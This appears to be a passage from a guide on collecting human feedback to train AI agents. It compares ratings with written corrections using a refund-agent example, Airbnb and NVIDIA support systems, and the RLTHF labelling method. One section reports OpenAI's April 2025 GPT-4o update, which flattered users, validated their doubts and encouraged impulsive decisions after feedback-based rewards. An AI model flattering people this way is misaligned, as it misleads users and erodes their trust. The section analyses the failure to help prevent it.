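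In the refund case, the hint might be "Refund only the damaged item". If it raises the probability of the $31.50 call from 0.05 to 0.9, the agent can learn from the difference, even though nobody has written out the call. Someone or something still has to find the faulty step and know what to say about it, so the hint supplies part of what a correction would. Cursor used this method alongside ordinary rewards and has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the hints.

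### The flattering chatbot

Verdicts can also make a system worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

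The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. A small group of users seemed to like the new model, and it generally scored well on automatic tests. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Corrections from users would probably not have prevented this. People who enjoy flattery would leave it in, and the unchanged answer would look like approval. Someone who asked for feedback on a business plan might even delete the criticism. Refund customers have a similar incentive, whether they give $84.00 a thumbs-up or type it into an edit box.

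Trained reviewers with a written standard would have been more useful, but they could have objected to the flattery with verdicts too, just as the expert testers noticed a problem without rewriting anything. The main advantage of corrections here is that engineers can read them. Engineers can tell what the model is about to learn from a hundred edits that remove criticism, but not from a hundred identical thumbs-up ratings. This helps only if someone reads the edits before training on them.

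### Combining signals at Airbnb

The Airbnb customer support system described earlier combined verdicts on its replies and documents with reports of documents it had missed. Such a report corrects the search step, since the support worker supplies a document the system failed to find. Each worker gave this feedback on about 11 cases a day, alongside their normal work.

After training on this feedback, the system found 71% of the relevant documents among its top 75 results, up from 63%. People preferred the new replies in 60% of comparisons and the old ones in 33%. Zhao and colleagues did not isolate how much the missing documents contributed, but they did test two kinds of verdict:

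| Training data for the reply model | Helpfulness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new preferences | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences between replies | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, filtered by whether workers used the reply | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Using preferences alone produced the most helpful replies but made the citations worse. Adding the second verdict fixed the citations, though it made the replies somewhat less helpful. As with GPT-4o, a verdict that seemed useful on its own harmed something it didn't measure, but here adding another verdict was enough to fix the problem.

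In about 2,000 of the study's cases, workers gave some of their feedback during the conversation and some afterward. For choices and ratings, the delay made no meaningful difference. For missing documents, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the answers workers gave immediately and 63.9% of those they gave later. A refund team may therefore be able to postpone verdicts, but should collect corrections while the reviewer still remembers the case.

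Zhao and colleagues did not use the workers' edits to replies as a separate signal, so their results don't show whether the edits would have added anything. The Cursor and OpenAI accounts don't compare verdicts with edits either. The 2022 chatbot study tested both, and combining them worked best.

### Choosing which cases deserve more work

A mixed design collects verdicts widely and asks for corrections only on selected failures. The verdicts help find problems, but the fixes come from another source. At NVIDIA, for example, thumbs-down ratings exposed some wrongly routed questions. Shukla and colleagues then replaced the 70-billion-parameter routing model with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one, which was 96% accurate and much faster.

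Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, show how much a team can save by directing human effort to the right cases. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model labels every preference pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, and the researchers measure how strongly it agrees with each one.
3. They keep the labels with strong agreement, reverse those with strong disagreement, and have people label pairs from the doubtful region in between.
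4. A new reward model trains on the trusted labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated several times. The process then starts again from step 2.

On a dataset of conversations, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% while people labeled only 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labeled. Language models trained with DPO on the resulting data did slightly better than those trained on entirely human labels. They won 58.1% of comparisons with an SFT model on conversations, compared with 55.7% for the models trained on human labels, and 62.3% on summaries, compared with 60.2%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less.

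Selecting the right pairs was not enough by itself. Without repeating the human labels and removing doubtful ones, accuracy on conversations reached only 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few good labels can easily have too little effect among thousands of bad ones, and a refund team that adds 60 corrections to a large set of automatic labels would probably have the same problem.

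People in this study only chose between existing outputs, so it supports targeting human effort but doesn't show that rewriting is worthwhile. Based on the sampling argument, a team could test whether a rejected output needs rewriting by rerunning the agent from the step where the error began. Verdicts or software can select any good outputs that result, but if there are none, the case needs a correction or another outside source.

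In the earlier refund example, nine of 20 reruns from the agent's reasoning avoided the $84.00 refund. If those nine paid $31.50, the agent can already get this case right, and nobody needs to write the answer for it. Repeated failures are harder to interpret, because an agent that produces no good output in 20 attempts could still have as much as a 14% chance of producing one on each attempt. If it produces none in 300, that chance is probably below 1%.

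### A week with 40 reviewer hours

Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 refunds a week and makes mistakes in 10% of them, and the company can pay for 40 hours of reviewing. Software checks the amounts in every case, so each refund gets at least an automatic verdict. It flags 240 suspicious refunds, including those that customers complained about, and half of these turn out to be wrong. The team could spend its hours like this (all the numbers are invented):

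| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on randomly chosen refunds | 300 | 2 | 10 |
| Verdicts on flagged refunds | 240 | 2 | 8 |
| Confirming good outputs found by rerunning the agent | 90 | 2 | 3 |
| Writing corrections | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Blind checks of the corrections | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Planted errors and disagreements between reviewers | | | 4 |

The flagged refunds contain 120 mistakes and the randomly sampled ones about 30. Random sampling finds mistakes inefficiently, but the team needs it to catch the kinds nobody reports. Of these 150 mistakes, reruns produce a good output for 90, and people write corrections for the other 60.

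If the team spent all 40 hours on verdicts, it could review 1,200 refunds instead of 540. But it would still have no good output for cases like those 60, however many verdicts it gave on the same wrong refunds. If reviewers corrected all 150 mistakes by hand, the writing alone would take 30 hours, and much of it would duplicate what the agent could already do.

The 12 minutes are for cases where the reviewer has to rewrite a message or work through several steps. If only the amount is wrong, the reviewer should enter the right one immediately, since that takes a few seconds and saves a rerun.

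The team should measure these times before relying on the plan. In the Airbnb study, choosing between two replies took a median of 1.3 minutes but a mean of 4.0, because a few cases took very long. A budget has to use the mean. At four minutes each, the 630 verdicts and confirmations in the table would take 42 hours and leave no time for corrections.

After each round of training, the team can rerun the 60 corrected cases. If the agent now gets one of them right in about six of 20 attempts, eight attempts will usually include a good output, so the team can switch to verdicts for that case. Reviewers can spend the time saved correcting mistakes the agent still makes every time. If corrections haven't helped with a particular mistake at all, the team should check whether the agent has the information it needs, because feedback can't teach it to follow a policy it can't read.
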